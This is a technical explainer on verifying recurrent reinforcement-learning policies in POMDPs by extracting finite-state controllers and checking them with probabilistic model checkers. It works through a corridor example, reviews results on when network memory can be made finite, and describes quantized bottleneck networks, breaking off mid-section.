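# Extracting Finite-State Controllers from Recurrent Policies to Verify Them in POMDPs

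## Recurrent policies, finite-state controllers and what a model checker can check

A recurrent neural network has a memory: at each step it combines its new input with a vector of numbers kept from the step before. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to maximize a reward, often uses such networks when the agent sees only part of its environment, because the right action may depend on something the agent saw much earlier. The trained networks can perform well, but it is hard to prove anything about them. For example, an engineer may want to know that a vehicle's probability of crashing is below some bound, but test drives give only an estimate.

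A probabilistic model checker is a program that takes a mathematical model of a system involving chance and a precise requirement, and computes, rather than estimates, whether the model meets the requirement. The standard algorithms need a system with finitely many states, but the memory of a recurrent network can take infinitely many values. A finite machine that imitates the trained network avoids this problem, and researchers have worked on extracting such machines since the early 1990s. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, extract a finite-state controller from the network, combine it with a model of the environment, and use a model checker to check the combination against a requirement written in temporal logic. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model)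 POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, take the same approach with a different training method and different extraction methods.

### The environment, and what the agent can know of it

The environment model in this work is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It extends an ordinary Markov decision process, which has a set S of states, a finite set A of actions, and a transition function T, where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. A POMDP adds a finite set Z of observations and a function O that assigns an observation to each state. The agent receives only O(s), not s itself. It cannot distinguish between states with the same observation, so those states must offer the same actions. Some definitions let O return a probability distribution over observations. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers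 of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) mentions a known transformation that turns this general case into the simple one with a polynomially larger set of states.

An agent starts at the entrance of a corridor, where a sign points left or right, each with probability 1/2. It sees the sign only once. At each later step it is in another, identical corridor cell with probability 0.8 or at a junction with probability 0.2. It can only move forward before the junction, and only turn left or right at it. Turning the way the sign pointed leads to the goal, and turning the other way leads to a trap it cannot leave. The agent must reach the goal with probability at least 0.95.

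This POMDP has eight states: cue-L, cue-R, corridor-L, corridor-R, junction-L, junction-R, goal and trap. The corridor and junction each need two states because the environment's state must still record which way the sign pointed after the agent has walked past it. The six observations are the two cues, "corridor", "junction", "goal" and "trap". The example is a variant of the T-maze, a memory task on which *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) showed that a recurrent network can learn to link events far apart in time.

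A history is the sequence of observations and actions up to the present step, and a policy is a function that assigns to each history a probability distribution over actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current observation. In an ordinary Markov decision process that is enough: some memoryless policy attains the highest possible probability of reaching a goal. Under partial observability it is not enough, and the corridor shows why. A memoryless policy has only one decision to make there, the probability p of turning left at the junction. The two junction states look alike, so p is the same in both. If the sign pointed left, the agent succeeds with probability p, and if it pointed right, with probability 1 − p. Overall:

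½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½

Every memoryless policy, randomised or not, therefore reaches the goal with probability exactly 1/2, far below 0.95.

One way to compress a history without losing anything that matters is the belief, the probability distribution over environment states given everything the agent has seen and done. After action a and new observation z′, the new belief in a state s′ with O(s′) = z′ is

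b′(s′) = (1/c) · Σ_s b(s) · T(s′ | s, a)

where c is the number that makes the new beliefs sum to one. States with any other observation get belief zero. In the corridor, an agent that saw the left cue puts all its belief on corridor-L from then on. An agent that somehow missed the cue would stay at one half for each side however far it walked, since corridor cells are equally likely on both. In many other POMDPs the belief can keep taking new values as the history grows, so that a table with one action for each belief would never end. Planners that work with beliefs therefore face an infinite set of them, and the space of all probability distributions over the states, from which the beliefs come, is uncountable.

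### Networks and controllers as two kinds of memory

A recurrent policy summarizes the history in a hidden state h, a vector of d real numbers. It consists of two trained functions. The memory update f takes the old hidden state and the new observation and returns the new hidden state, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_t). The action function g then returns a distribution over actions, g(h_t). Some networks, such as those of Carr and colleagues, also feed the last action into f. Training does not require any component of h to have a particular meaning, though Carr and colleagues expect the hidden state to track the belief indirectly.

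A finite-state controller is also a policy, but its memory is a finite set N of nodes. It has an initial node, an action rule α and a memory update δ. When the controller is in node n and observes z, it draws an action a with probability α(a | n, z), then moves to node n′ with probability δ(n′ | n, z, a). A controller with a single node is a memoryless policy.

Two nodes, nL and nR, are enough for the corridor, with nL as the initial node. The controller moves to nR on the right cue and stays in nL on the left cue. No other observation changes the node. The agent moves forward until the junction, where it turns left in nL and right in nR. The node at the junction always matches the sign, so the agent always turns correctly.

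A controller's nodes can store the agent's past actions rather than facts about the environment. Carr and colleagues give a small POMDP with three starting states that look the same. Always going up reaches the goal with probability 1/3. A two-node controller that goes up on the first step and down on the next meets a threshold of 0.9, and its memory holds only the agent's last move.

The corridor controller uses both its node and the current observation to choose an action. Automata theory calls this a Mealy machine, in which outputs belong to transitions. In a Moore machine, the output depends on the node alone: the new observation moves the controller to a node, and that node fixes the action distribution. A Moore controller for the corridor therefore needs four nodes, while the Mealy controller has two. The four are "go forward, the sign pointed left", "go forward, the sign pointed right",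 "turn left" and "turn right".

Amato, Bonet and Zilberstein explain in *Finite-State Controllers Based on Mealy Machines for Centralized and Decentralized POMDPs* (2010) that any Moore controller can be converted to a Mealy controller with the same number of nodes by making the action at each node the same for all observations. Converting a Mealy controller to a Moore controller can require up to one Moore node for each combination of Mealy node and action. For example, if a task can be solved by a reactive policy, which maps each observation to an action, one Mealy node is enough, but a Moore controller needs as many nodes as there are observations. A one-node Moore controller must use the same action distribution whatever the agent observes, so it is weaker than a memoryless policy. On their benchmarks, the Mealy version always did better than the Moore version.

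A recurrent policy has the form of a Moore machine, since the output of g depends only on the hidden state after f has updated it with the observation. Hudák and colleagues nevertheless extract Mealy controllers, because these need fewer nodes. The literature uses these terms loosely. For example, Carr and colleagues use "Moore machines" for controllers whose action depends on both the node and the observation, which are Mealy controllers in the sense above. Definitions also differ on whether the memory update uses the observation before the action or the one after it. Junges and colleagues show that the difference is one of timing. Their version uses the earlier observation, so it lags one step behind, and adding an intermediate state after every action lets the memory catch up.

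### The induced Markov chain

Once the controller is fixed, no choices remain. The environment moves by chance, the controller moves by chance or by rule, and the two together form a Markov chain, a system in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. Its states are pairs ⟨s, n⟩ of an environment state and a memory node. With z = O(s), the probability of moving from one pair to another is

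P(⟨s′, n′⟩ | ⟨s, n⟩) = Σ_a α(a | n, z) · T(s′ | s, a) · δ(n′ | n, z, a)

Each term is the probability that the controller picks action a, times the probability that a takes the environment to s′, times the probability that the memory then moves to n′. In an example from Junges and colleagues, the controller chooses an action with probability 0.5, the action leads to the next state with probability 0.6, and the memory stays in its node with probability 0.5, so the transition has probability 0.5 · 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.15. If the memory update does not depend on the action, as in the controllers of Hudák and colleagues, δ can be moved in front of the sum.

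The corridor and its two-node controller have 8 · 2 = 16 pairs. The chain starts in ⟨cue-L, nL⟩ or ⟨cue-R, nL⟩, each with probability 1/2, and from there can reach only the pairs in this table.

| Pair | Next pair, with probability |
|---|---|
| ⟨cue-L, nL⟩ | ⟨corridor-L, nL⟩ 0.8; ⟨junction-L, nL⟩ 0.2 |
| ⟨cue-R, nL⟩ | ⟨corridor-R, nR⟩ 0.8; ⟨junction-R, nR⟩ 0.2 |
| ⟨corridor-L, nL⟩ | ⟨corridor-L, nL⟩ 0.8; ⟨junction-L, nL⟩ 0.2 |
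| ⟨corridor-R, nR⟩ | ⟨corridor-R, nR⟩ 0.8; ⟨junction-R, nR⟩ 0.2 |
| ⟨junction-L, nL⟩ | ⟨goal, nL⟩ 1 |
| ⟨junction-R, nR⟩ | ⟨goal, nR⟩ 1 |
| ⟨goal, nL⟩ | ⟨goal, nL⟩ 1 |
| ⟨goal, nR⟩ | ⟨goal, nR⟩ 1 |

These are eight of the sixteen pairs. The eight unreachable pairs are the two cue states with node nR, the corridor and junction states with the node that contradicts the sign, and the trap with either node. The controller never reaches the trap, so it cannot fail.

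A model checker gets the same answer by a procedure that works for any finite chain. Let x(c) be the probability of eventually reaching the goal from pair c. For goal pairs x = 1. For pairs from which no path leads to the goal, x = 0. For every other pair,

x(c) = Σ_c′ P(c′ | c) · x(c′)

which is one linear equation per unknown. A search through the graph has to find the zero pairs first, because the equation alone would not fix them: a trap that leads only to itself gives x = x, which any number satisfies. In the corridor the equation for ⟨corridor-L, nL⟩ is x = 0.8 · x + 0.2 · 1, so x = 1. The right-hand side is symmetric, and the value at the start is ½ · 1 + ½ · 1 = 1.

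The equations do more work when the controller is imperfect. Suppose that in every corridor cell the memory slips to the other node with probability e. Now 14 of the 16 pairs are reachable, the trap included. Write x for the probability of success from a corridor cell with the correct node and y for the same with the wrong node:

x = 0.8 · ((1 − e) · x + e · y) + 0.2 · (1 − e)

y = 0.8 · ((1 − e) · y + e · x) + 0.2 · e

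For e = 0.01 the solution is x ≈ 0.954, and the value at the start, where the agent may come straight to the junction, is 0.8 · x + 0.2 ≈ 0.963. For e = 0.02 the value at the start is about 0.931, so only the first controller meets the requirement of 0.95. An estimate from a hundred simulated runs of either controller would have a standard error of two to three percentage points, which is too large to tell reliably whether the controller meets the requirement.

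Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm build the chain and solve the equations automatically. Carr and colleagues report that such methods scale to billions of states.

### Writing down the requirement

The requirement has to be as precise as the model. The simplest kind is a reachability specification with a threshold, which bounds the probability of ever reaching some state. The corridor's requirement is P≥0.95(♦ goal), where ♦ means "eventually", so the policy must reach the goal with probability at least 0.95. A specification can also set an upper bound, as in P≤0.1(♦ crit), which limits the probability of ever reaching a critical state to 10%.

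Often the agent must also avoid certain states on its way to the goal. The specification P>λ(¬B U G), which Junges and colleagues use throughout, requires that the agent reach a state in G without first entering a state in B, with probability above λ; U stands for "until". The linear equations stay the same, except that the probability for each state in B is now set to zero. In the corridor, requiring the agent to avoid the trap changes nothing, because the trap has no exit. The two specifications would differ if the agent could leave the trap and then reach the goal.

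A bound on expected cost limits the average cost the agent accumulates before reaching the goal. If each action in the corridor costs 1, the expected cost from the junction is 1. From a corridor cell, the expected cost k satisfies k = 1 + 0.8 · k + 0.2 · 1, so k = 6. From the start it is 1 + 0.8 · 6 + 0.2 · 1, which is also 6. The two-node controller therefore satisfies a specification that allows at most 10 steps on average. Such a bound is meaningful only if the agent reaches the goal with probability one, which rules out the memoryless policies.

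Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express these path conditions and many more. Its formulas combine atomic propositions, which are true or false in each state, using the connectives "not", "and" and "or" and the temporal operators ○ (next), U (until), ♦ (eventually) and □ (always). A formula is true or false of an infinite run of the system. The formula p U q, for example, holds if q is true at some step and p is true at every step before it. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) classify common LTL patterns in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*. A safety formula □p requires that p always hold, as in collision avoidance. A response formula □(p → ♦q) requires that q follow whenever p occurs; in one of their examples, a robot that receives a parking signal must eventually go to its parking region. A specification for a POMDP under a controller can bound the probability that an LTL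 formula holds. To check it, the software translates the formula into an automaton (a deterministic Rabin automaton, for most probabilistic tools) that runs alongside the environment, which again reduces the problem to reaching certain states.

A positive result proves a property of the model, and Wongpiromsarn and colleagues stress that the guarantee does not automatically extend to the physical system. For example, if the true chance of arriving at the junction were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the slipping controller with e = 0.01 would have more time to lose the cue, and its success probability would fall to about 0.92.

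### Why the network has no such chain

A network in a POMDP also induces a Markov chain, on pairs of environment state and hidden state, but this chain can have infinitely many states. Suppose one component of the hidden state stores the cue as a sign, starting at 1 after the left cue and −1 after the right cue, and each corridor cell multiplies it by 0.9. Over the first four cells after a left cue, it takes the values 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.6561, and it never returns to an earlier value. Each additional cell adds a new state to the chain, so if the corridor can be arbitrarily long, there is no finite list of unknowns to solve for.

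Whether the endless list matters depends on how the network uses this number. If it turns left whenever the number is positive, it always turns correctly, and the two-node controller reproduces its behaviour exactly. If instead it turns left with probability (1 + h)/2, where h is the stored number, its probability of turning correctly falls towards ½ as the corridor gets longer. Its overall success probability, summed as a geometric series, is ½ + ½ · 0.2/(1 − 0.8 · 0.9) = 6/7, or about 0.857, which violates the specification. The two-node controller still matches this network after every history if it switches nodes with probability 0.05 per cell.

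Both calculations require the memory update to be a simple formula. A trained network has many hidden components that interact nonlinearly, and Hudák and colleagues note that the value of such a policy cannot in general be computed in closed form, so practitioners estimate it by simulation. One can also unroll the network, treating a run of fixed length as one large network without recurrence, but this covers runs only up to that length, and checking every possible sequence of that length is intractable. Extraction methods replace the hidden state with a finite set of states, for instance through quantization, which rounds the hidden vector to a few discrete values.

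### Hard to find, easy to check

In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved that no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy succeeds with probability above a given threshold, and that approximate versions of the question are also undecidable. But checking a given finite controller requires only the graph search and linear equations above, so it takes time polynomial in the number of pairs.

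Searching for a controller with a fixed number of nodes falls between these two. A controller with k nodes is equivalent to a memoryless policy on a larger POMDP, in which each state includes the current node, the agent observes that node, and each action also chooses the next one. Finding a good controller of fixed size is therefore as hard as finding a good memoryless policy. The problem is NP-complete for deterministic controllers, as *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) states. For randomised ones, Junges and colleagues list it as NP-hard and solvable in polynomial space. The larger POMDP also grows quickly with k. In one scenario in the survey *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022), the POMDP has about 6,000 states for a memoryless policy and 288,000 with a memory bound of five. The extra memory cut the average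 length of the agent's path by about half.

*Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1996) showed that solving a POMDP sometimes yields a finite controller directly, but this is infeasible for large models. An alternative to systematic search is to train a recurrent network, extract a finite controller from it and verify that controller with a model checker. Carr and colleagues describe this method as sound but incomplete. A controller that passes the check satisfies the specification in the model, but failing to find one does not show that none exists.

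## When a network's continuous memory can be replaced by finitely many states

### What it means for a controller to match a network

A finite-state controller is equivalent to a network if, after every history that can occur in the POMDP, both choose each action with the same probability. In the corridor the agent never sees a second sign, so it does not matter what either policy would do after one. If the controller updates its memory at random, the history does not determine the node, so the comparison uses the controller's action probabilities averaged over the nodes it may be in. Equivalent policies give every run of the environment the same probability, so whatever a model checker proves about one also holds for the other.

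A controller can also approximate a network. Its action probabilities may be close to the network's after every history, or only after most. A later section covers how much the differences can change the probability of success.

Matching the network's performance is a much weaker requirement than matching its behavior. In the corridor, a policy that always turns left and one that always turns right both reach the goal with probability 1/2, yet they take opposite actions at every junction. A matching score is therefore weak evidence that a controller behaves like the network.

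### Which networks have a finite equivalent

Automata theory treats two memory states as the same if they produce the same outputs for every future input sequence. Kolen argues in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that any extraction method should respect this definition. The definition also gives a test for whether an equivalent controller exists. Assuming for simplicity that every sequence of observations can occur, two histories belong to the same class if the network's action distributions agree after both, and still agree whenever the same actions and observations are added to each.

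A finite-state controller with a deterministic memory update can exactly match the network if and only if histories fall into finitely many classes, where histories in the same class lead to the same future behavior. If there are finitely many classes, each can serve as a memory node. Conversely, two histories that lead a controller to the same node also lead to the same future behavior, so a controller with k nodes can produce at most k classes.

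Finitely many states can be enough to replace a network's memory even when its hidden state takes infinitely many values. In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) study networks that read a string one symbol at a time and output a probability distribution over the next symbol. These have the same form as a recurrent policy, with symbols in place of observations and predictions in place of action distributions. In one example the alphabet has a single letter, so a history is a number of steps t. From step 1 the hidden state is (t, t − 1), which never repeats, but the prediction depends only on the difference between the two numbers, which is always 1. The network gives the letter a probability close to 1 at step 0, and after that gives the letter and the end of the string probability 1/2 each. A controller with one node for step 0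 and another for all later steps reproduces these predictions exactly.

A finite equivalent can also be much larger than the network. Another example network by Chen and colleagues has three neurons and predicts the letter a hundred times, then the end of the string. A deterministic controller needs 101 nodes, one for each predicted letter and one for the time after the last. Changing two of the network's weights would raise the number to a billion without adding a neuron.

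Other networks have no finite equivalent. Suppose a coin lands on its favoured side with probability 0.8, and heads and tails are equally likely to be the favoured side. The agent watches the tosses and is occasionally prompted to name the favoured side. After H heads and T tails, its belief that the coin favours heads is 1/(1 + 4^(T − H)). A run of heads gives 0.8, 0.941, 0.985 and so on, with a new value at every toss. A network can track this belief with one number, d = H − T, by adding 1 for heads and subtracting 1 for tails. It answers "heads" if d is positive and "tails" otherwise.

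If one history of this network consists of n heads and another of more than n, then after n further tails the first has d = 0 and the second has d > 0, so the answers differ. Runs of heads of different lengths are therefore in different classes, and there are infinitely many classes. Random memory updates do not help, because the network's answers are deterministic. After any history, all nodes that a matching controller might be in would have to give the same answer. The set of those nodes could then serve as a deterministic memory, with at most 2^k values for k nodes.

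Random updates can help when the network's own action probabilities vary. The corridor network that turns left with probability (1 + h)/2 has infinitely many classes because that probability changes with the corridor's length. The two-node controller with random switching still matches it exactly.

A coin controller that stops counting at −3 and 3 has seven nodes. After five heads followed by three tails, it is at 0 and outputs "tails", while the network is at 2 and outputs "heads". In the long run the controller is correct about 99% of the time, while the network's accuracy tends to 100%. Adding nodes narrows this gap, but no finite number of nodes eliminates it.

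### The objection from finite precision

A computer stores each component of the hidden state in a fixed number of bits, so every network that runs on real hardware has finitely many hidden states and is, strictly speaking, a finite machine. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, cite a proof of this by Korsky and a co-author for finite-precision networks with one layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, repeatedly adding 1 gets stuck at 2^24 = 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent the next integer. The coin network is then exactly a controller with 33,554,433 nodes that stops counting at that number in either direction.

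A model checker might be able to check that machine, since its states form a simple line of counts. In general, though, there are far too many states. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) uses eight hidden units for its smallest tasks. Eight 32-bit numbers can take 2^256, or about 10^77, combinations of values, while model checkers handle billions of states. The network may never reach most of these combinations, but finding the ones it does reach can mean following an enormous number of histories.

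Some architectures can count in practice even with limited precision. Marzouk and de la Higuera report a result by Weiss and colleagues that finite-precision LSTMs, recurrent networks with a separate memory channel, can simulate counter machines, while simple recurrent networks and GRUs, a simplified variant of the LSTM, cannot. It is therefore useful to ask whether a small controller matches a given trained network. Koul and colleagues note that not every recurrent policy has a compact quantized form.

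### Extraction in the 1990s

Early work on extraction mostly used tasks with a known finite solution. Researchers trained networks to recognize regular languages, the sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognize. One example is the set of strings of 0s and 1s without three consecutive 0s. They hoped the network's hidden vectors would form clusters, each corresponding to a state of the automaton.

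Zeng, Goodman and Smyth built discrete states into the network itself in *Learning Finite State Machines with Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks* (1993). As Kolen describes their method, they replaced the continuous function in the memory update with a step function, and kept the continuous one only for training. Every hidden vector then sits at a corner of a hypercube, so a network with N units has at most 2^N hidden states. Kolen doubted that this counts as self-clustering, since the step function forces the vectors into the corners. He also noted that tractable algorithms for learning finite automata already existed.

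Das and Mozer, in *A Hybrid Gradient-Descent/Clustering Technique for Finite State Machine Induction* (1994), instead built clustering into training. They assumed that the task needs a finite set of internal states and that the actual hidden vector is one of these, corrupted by noise from inaccurate weights. Their network learns to recover the discrete state.

In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) left the network continuous and partitioned its hidden space after training.

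1. Divide the output range of each of the N hidden neurons into q equal intervals. This cuts the hidden space into q^N boxes.
2. Start from the network's initial hidden vector and feed it every symbol of the alphabet. Each new box that the network reaches becomes a state of the automaton. The state accepts if the output neuron is above 0.5.
3. Continue from each new box in the same way, using the first vector that reached it. If a symbol leads to a box already on the list, record the transition and go no further along that path.
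4. Stop when no new boxes appear, then merge all states with the same future, using a standard minimization algorithm.

Eight neurons with q = 3 intervals each give 6,561 boxes, but the search visits only the boxes that the network reaches, usually far fewer. Omlin and Giles found that different values of q can yield different automata from the same network, even after minimization, and that several of these may classify all the training strings correctly. Among those, they preferred the automaton with the smallest q.

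Omlin and Giles wanted to recover the unknown language behind the training strings, so they judged an automaton by its accuracy on that language. An automaton may be more accurate than the network, but it then differs from the network on some strings. They trained 25 networks with eight neurons each on 1,000 strings labelled by a random ten-state automaton. On average, the networks misclassified 0.84% of strings up to length 15, but about 4.6% of random strings of length 100 or 1,000. Omlin and Giles attribute the difference to an internal representation that becomes unstable as strings get longer.

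### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued that a machine obtained in this way may be an illusion, partly because some networks are chaotic, so tiny differences between hidden vectors grow until they change the output. His example network has three hidden units and no input, and it outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. He started it from a thousand points within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the points lay on both sides of the boundary between A and B, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region that the network's states occupy.

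No finer grid solves this problem. Kolen's paper also lists the rule that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with the fractional part of 2x. If the interval is divided into a thousand cells, the points in one cell spread out twice as far at each step and cover the entire interval after ten steps, so the starting cell then gives no information about the output. A million cells extend the prediction to only twenty steps. An extraction method would find the same cell followed by different states at different times, and would report a machine with random transitions even though the system is deterministic.

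Kolen's other reason is that the complexity of a system's behavior can come from how the observer divides its states into regions. He considered a point rotating at constant speed, whose position an observer records at regular intervals as "left" or "right". The records of rotators with different speeds together form a language that no finite automaton can recognize but a context-free grammar, the next more powerful kind, can generate. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language needs a still more powerful grammar, even though the rotators have not changed.

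The rotator is an imperfect analogy for a policy because a policy's outputs are actions, and the researcher does not choose how to divide those up. Kolen's languages also describe a whole population of rotators, while extraction starts from one network. But the researcher does choose how to divide the hidden space, and Omlin and Giles obtained several automata from one network, which shows that this choice can matter.

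Kolen made an exception for engineering, where the network's actual dynamics may not matter if the aim is to obtain a finite machine and discard the network. This exception covers verifying an extracted controller and then running that controller, but not explaining the network or transferring the controller's guarantees to it.

### What Casey proved

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that a network performing a finite-state computation must organize its hidden space to mimic the minimal automaton for that computation. According to the textbook section *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (discrete-time recurrent neural network), if the network performs the computation robustly, its hidden space contains a separate region for each state of the automaton. Each region is closed, meaning it includes its boundary, and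 has a nonempty interior. From any point in a region, the network produces the same outputs as the automaton does from the matching state.

Two versions of the corridor network show why robustness matters. The first multiplies its stored number by 0.9 in each cell and turns according to the sign, and it is equivalent to a two-node controller. But its two regions, the positive and the negative numbers, touch at zero. After 22 cells the stored number is within 0.1 of zero, so a disturbance of 0.1 can flip its sign. The second version starts from 1 or −1 and updates its memory by h → tanh(2h). If h is at least 0.5, the next value is at least 0.76, so a disturbance of up to 0.2 leaves it above 0.5. The regions h ≥ 0.5 and h ≤ −0.5 are therefore closed under the update, even with these disturbances, and have a gap between them, so the network can keep the cue for any length of time.

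Casey also derived a corollary that a network whose hidden state is disturbed by noise can carry out only the algorithms that a finite automaton can. *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (Casey, 1998) replaces the original proof of the corollary, which was technically incorrect. Maass and Orponen, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, likewise showed that arbitrarily small noise reduces analog computational models to the power of finite automata. Gaussian noise is more limiting still. Maass and Sontag proved that networks with Gaussian noise cannot even recognize the strings that begin with 0, a task that, like the corridor, requires the network to remember its first observation indefinitely. Gaussian disturbances have no maximum size, so at every step there is some chance that one is large enough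 to erase the memory.

Casey's theorem resolves Kolen's objection for networks that robustly perform a finite-state computation. The minimal automaton for a given behaviour is unique up to the names of its states, so the regions depend on the behaviour rather than on the researcher's grid. The theorem does not cover Kolen's chaotic network, because arbitrarily close points in that network eventually give different outputs, so no region with an interior contains only points with the same future outputs.

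But a researcher cannot learn from the theorem which kind of network training has produced. Manolios and Fanelli (1994) observed in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* that networks can become true finite automata if they train for long enough. Omlin and Giles's networks, whose errors grew on long strings, had probably not reached that point.

*DTRNN based on sigmoid units* gives conditions that can be checked directly on a particular network. Each memory node is assigned a region of hidden space, and the regions must not overlap. The initial hidden state must lie in the initial node's region. For every region and every observation, the memory update must carry the whole region into the region of the next node. The output must be the same throughout each region. If these conditions hold, the network and the controller agree after every history,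 by induction on its length. The search by Omlin and Giles does not establish this agreement, because it follows only one vector from each box.

The condition on outputs is hard to meet for policies that choose actions at random. A policy that always takes its most probable action can easily take the same action across a whole region, but one that samples its actions usually changes its probabilities with every small change in h. In the tanh network, the stored number moves from 1 towards 0.9575, and its distance from that value shrinks about sixfold at each step without reaching zero. If the probability of turning left depends smoothly on h, it takes a new value at every step. No finite-state controller with deterministic memory is then equivalent to the network, although one with a few nodes comes extremely close.

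### No general algorithm for equivalence

Chen and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of recurrent networks, whether they are equivalent. Their proof covers single-layer ReLU networks with rational weights and exact arithmetic, and it builds on Siegelmann and Sontag's result that such a network can simulate any Turing machine. Chen and colleagues construct a network that simulates a given machine and, while the machine runs, assigns probability 1/2 each to the alphabet's only letter and to the end of the string. If the machine halts, these probabilities change at that step. The machine therefore never halts if and only if the network is equivalent to one that always assigns probability 1/2 to each. An algorithm that decided equivalence would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

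A network that always predicts 1/2 needs no memory, so a one-state automaton can replace it. But Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that no algorithm can decide whether a given ReLU network is equivalent to a given probabilistic automaton, even if the automaton has only one state. No algorithm can compute a distance between networks and automata either, since a distance of zero would mean equivalence. By contrast, *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) points out that two deterministic finite automata can be compared in polynomial time. The proofs for networks use an alphabet with one letter, so equivalence is undecidable even for an agent whose observations carry no information.

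These results rule out a method that works for every network, but a researcher may still prove equivalence for a particular one by finding suitable regions. The constructions also depend on exact arithmetic, because the simulated machine stores its data in the digits of a rational number, and rounding or noise would destroy those digits. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether the problem is undecidable for sigmoid and tanh units, which LSTMs and GRUs use.

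They also examined easier versions of the question. Checking agreement only on strings up to a given length is possible but can take exponential time. Approximate comparison is decidable if the network is consistent, meaning that its probabilities for all finite strings add up to one. The algorithm lists strings until those listed have a total probability above 1 − c in both models. Each remaining string then has a probability below c in both models, so its two probabilities cannot differ by more than c. Because this measure compares the probabilities of whole strings, two models can be close by this measure and still make very different predictions after an unlikely beginning.

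The approximate comparison is NP-hard when length is limited, even for finite-precision networks. But the network in that proof makes the same prediction whatever it has read. The problem is hard because the automaton can follow many paths for the same string, so the proof does not apply to controllers with deterministic memory.

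## Quantizing the hidden state with a bottleneck network

Omlin and Giles rounded hidden vectors after a network had produced them, so vectors that lead to different later behavior could be rounded to the same value. Koul and colleagues instead put the rounding inside the network's memory loop, so the network computes each new hidden state from a rounded one and its memory can take only finitely many values.

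### Rounding afterwards and rounding in the loop

The corridor network from earlier stores the cue as a number h, +1 for left and −1 for right, and multiplies it by 0.9 in each corridor cell. Suppose the junction leaves h unchanged and the agent may stand still there. The agent turns the way the cue indicated if |h| is above 0.3, and otherwise stands still forever. Eleven cells reduce |h| from 1 to 0.314 and twelve reduce it to 0.282, so the agent gets stuck after twelve or more cells, which happens in about 7% of runs.

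A researcher could run this network, record h at every step and round the recorded values afterwards. Values above 0.5 become +1, values below −0.5 become −1, and everything in between becomes 0. After a left cue, h rounds to +1 for the first six cells (0.9^6 ≈ 0.531) and to 0 from the seventh cell on (0.9^7 ≈ 0.478).

The rounded recordings do not define a deterministic controller. From node +1, the observation "corridor" usually leads to +1 but sometimes to 0. Runs with different cues can also end up in the same node. In the 21% of runs with at least seven corridor cells (0.8^7 ≈ 0.21), the rounded memory no longer distinguishes left from right, although the network still turns correctly in two thirds of those runs.

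The researcher has to resolve the conflict, and the choice changes the controller. Over many runs, 93% of the recorded corridor transitions from +1 lead back to +1 and 7% lead to 0. A controller that keeps only the more frequent transition never loses the cue. A controller that keeps both, as a random update with these probabilities, arrives at the junction in node 0 in 21% of runs. In those runs it can do no better than guess, so its overall success probability is at most 0.895, compared with 0.931 for the network.

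Rounding inside the loop avoids the conflict. A corridor cell changes a memory of +1 to 0.9, which rounds back to +1 before the next step. The memory therefore stays at +1 or −1 however long the corridor is, and the agent always turns correctly. The next rounded value depends only on the current rounded value and the observation, so each node has at most one successor for each observation.

However, the quantized network is not equivalent to the original. After twelve corridor cells, the original stands still, while the quantized network turns. Rounding fixes a fault in the original network's memory, so a proof that the quantized network always succeeds would not hold for the original.

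### How the bottleneck learns to round

In the corridor, the thresholds were easy to choose by hand. A real hidden state has many components with no evident meaning, so Koul and colleagues train an autoencoder to do the rounding. They first run the trained network in its environment and record the hidden state and the observation features at each step. The observation features are the numbers the network's first layers compute from the raw observation. They can collect as many records as they like.

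They then train two quantized bottleneck networks (QBNs), one on the features and one on the hidden states. An autoencoder consists of an encoder E, which compresses a vector into a few numbers, and a decoder D, which tries to restore the vector from them. A QBN rounds the numbers in the middle to −1, 0 or +1, so its output for a vector x is

b(x) = D(quantize(E(x)))

Training makes b(x) as close to x as possible. A QBN with B middle units has at most 3^B codes, or 81 for four units and 6,561 for eight. Koul and colleagues chose three levels per unit because they hoped to interpret a unit's value as a negative influence, no influence or a positive one. Each vector is a separate training example, so the QBNs do not have to learn about sequences. On the small tasks, the QBNs trained much faster than the recurrent network.

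The encoder's outputs must lie between −1 and 1 before rounding. The usual choice for this is the function tanh, but its slope near zero is close to 1, so small inputs quickly produce values away from zero, and units rarely settle at level 0. Koul and colleagues use a function that Pitis had proposed:

φ(x) = 1.5 · tanh(x) + 0.5 · tanh(−3x)

The slopes of the two terms at zero, 1.5 and −1.5, cancel, so the curve is flat there. It still approaches −1 and 1 at the ends. An input of 0.3 gives 0.08, while tanh would give 0.29. The unit rounds to 0 for inputs between about −0.8 and 0.8, compared with −0.55 and 0.55 for tanh.

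Rounding is a problem for training because gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the error changes with it. A small change in a number usually does not change what it rounds to, so the derivative of rounding is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist, and the encoder would learn nothing. The paper uses the straight-through estimator, which rounds normally when computing the output but treats the derivative of rounding as 1 when computing the gradient.

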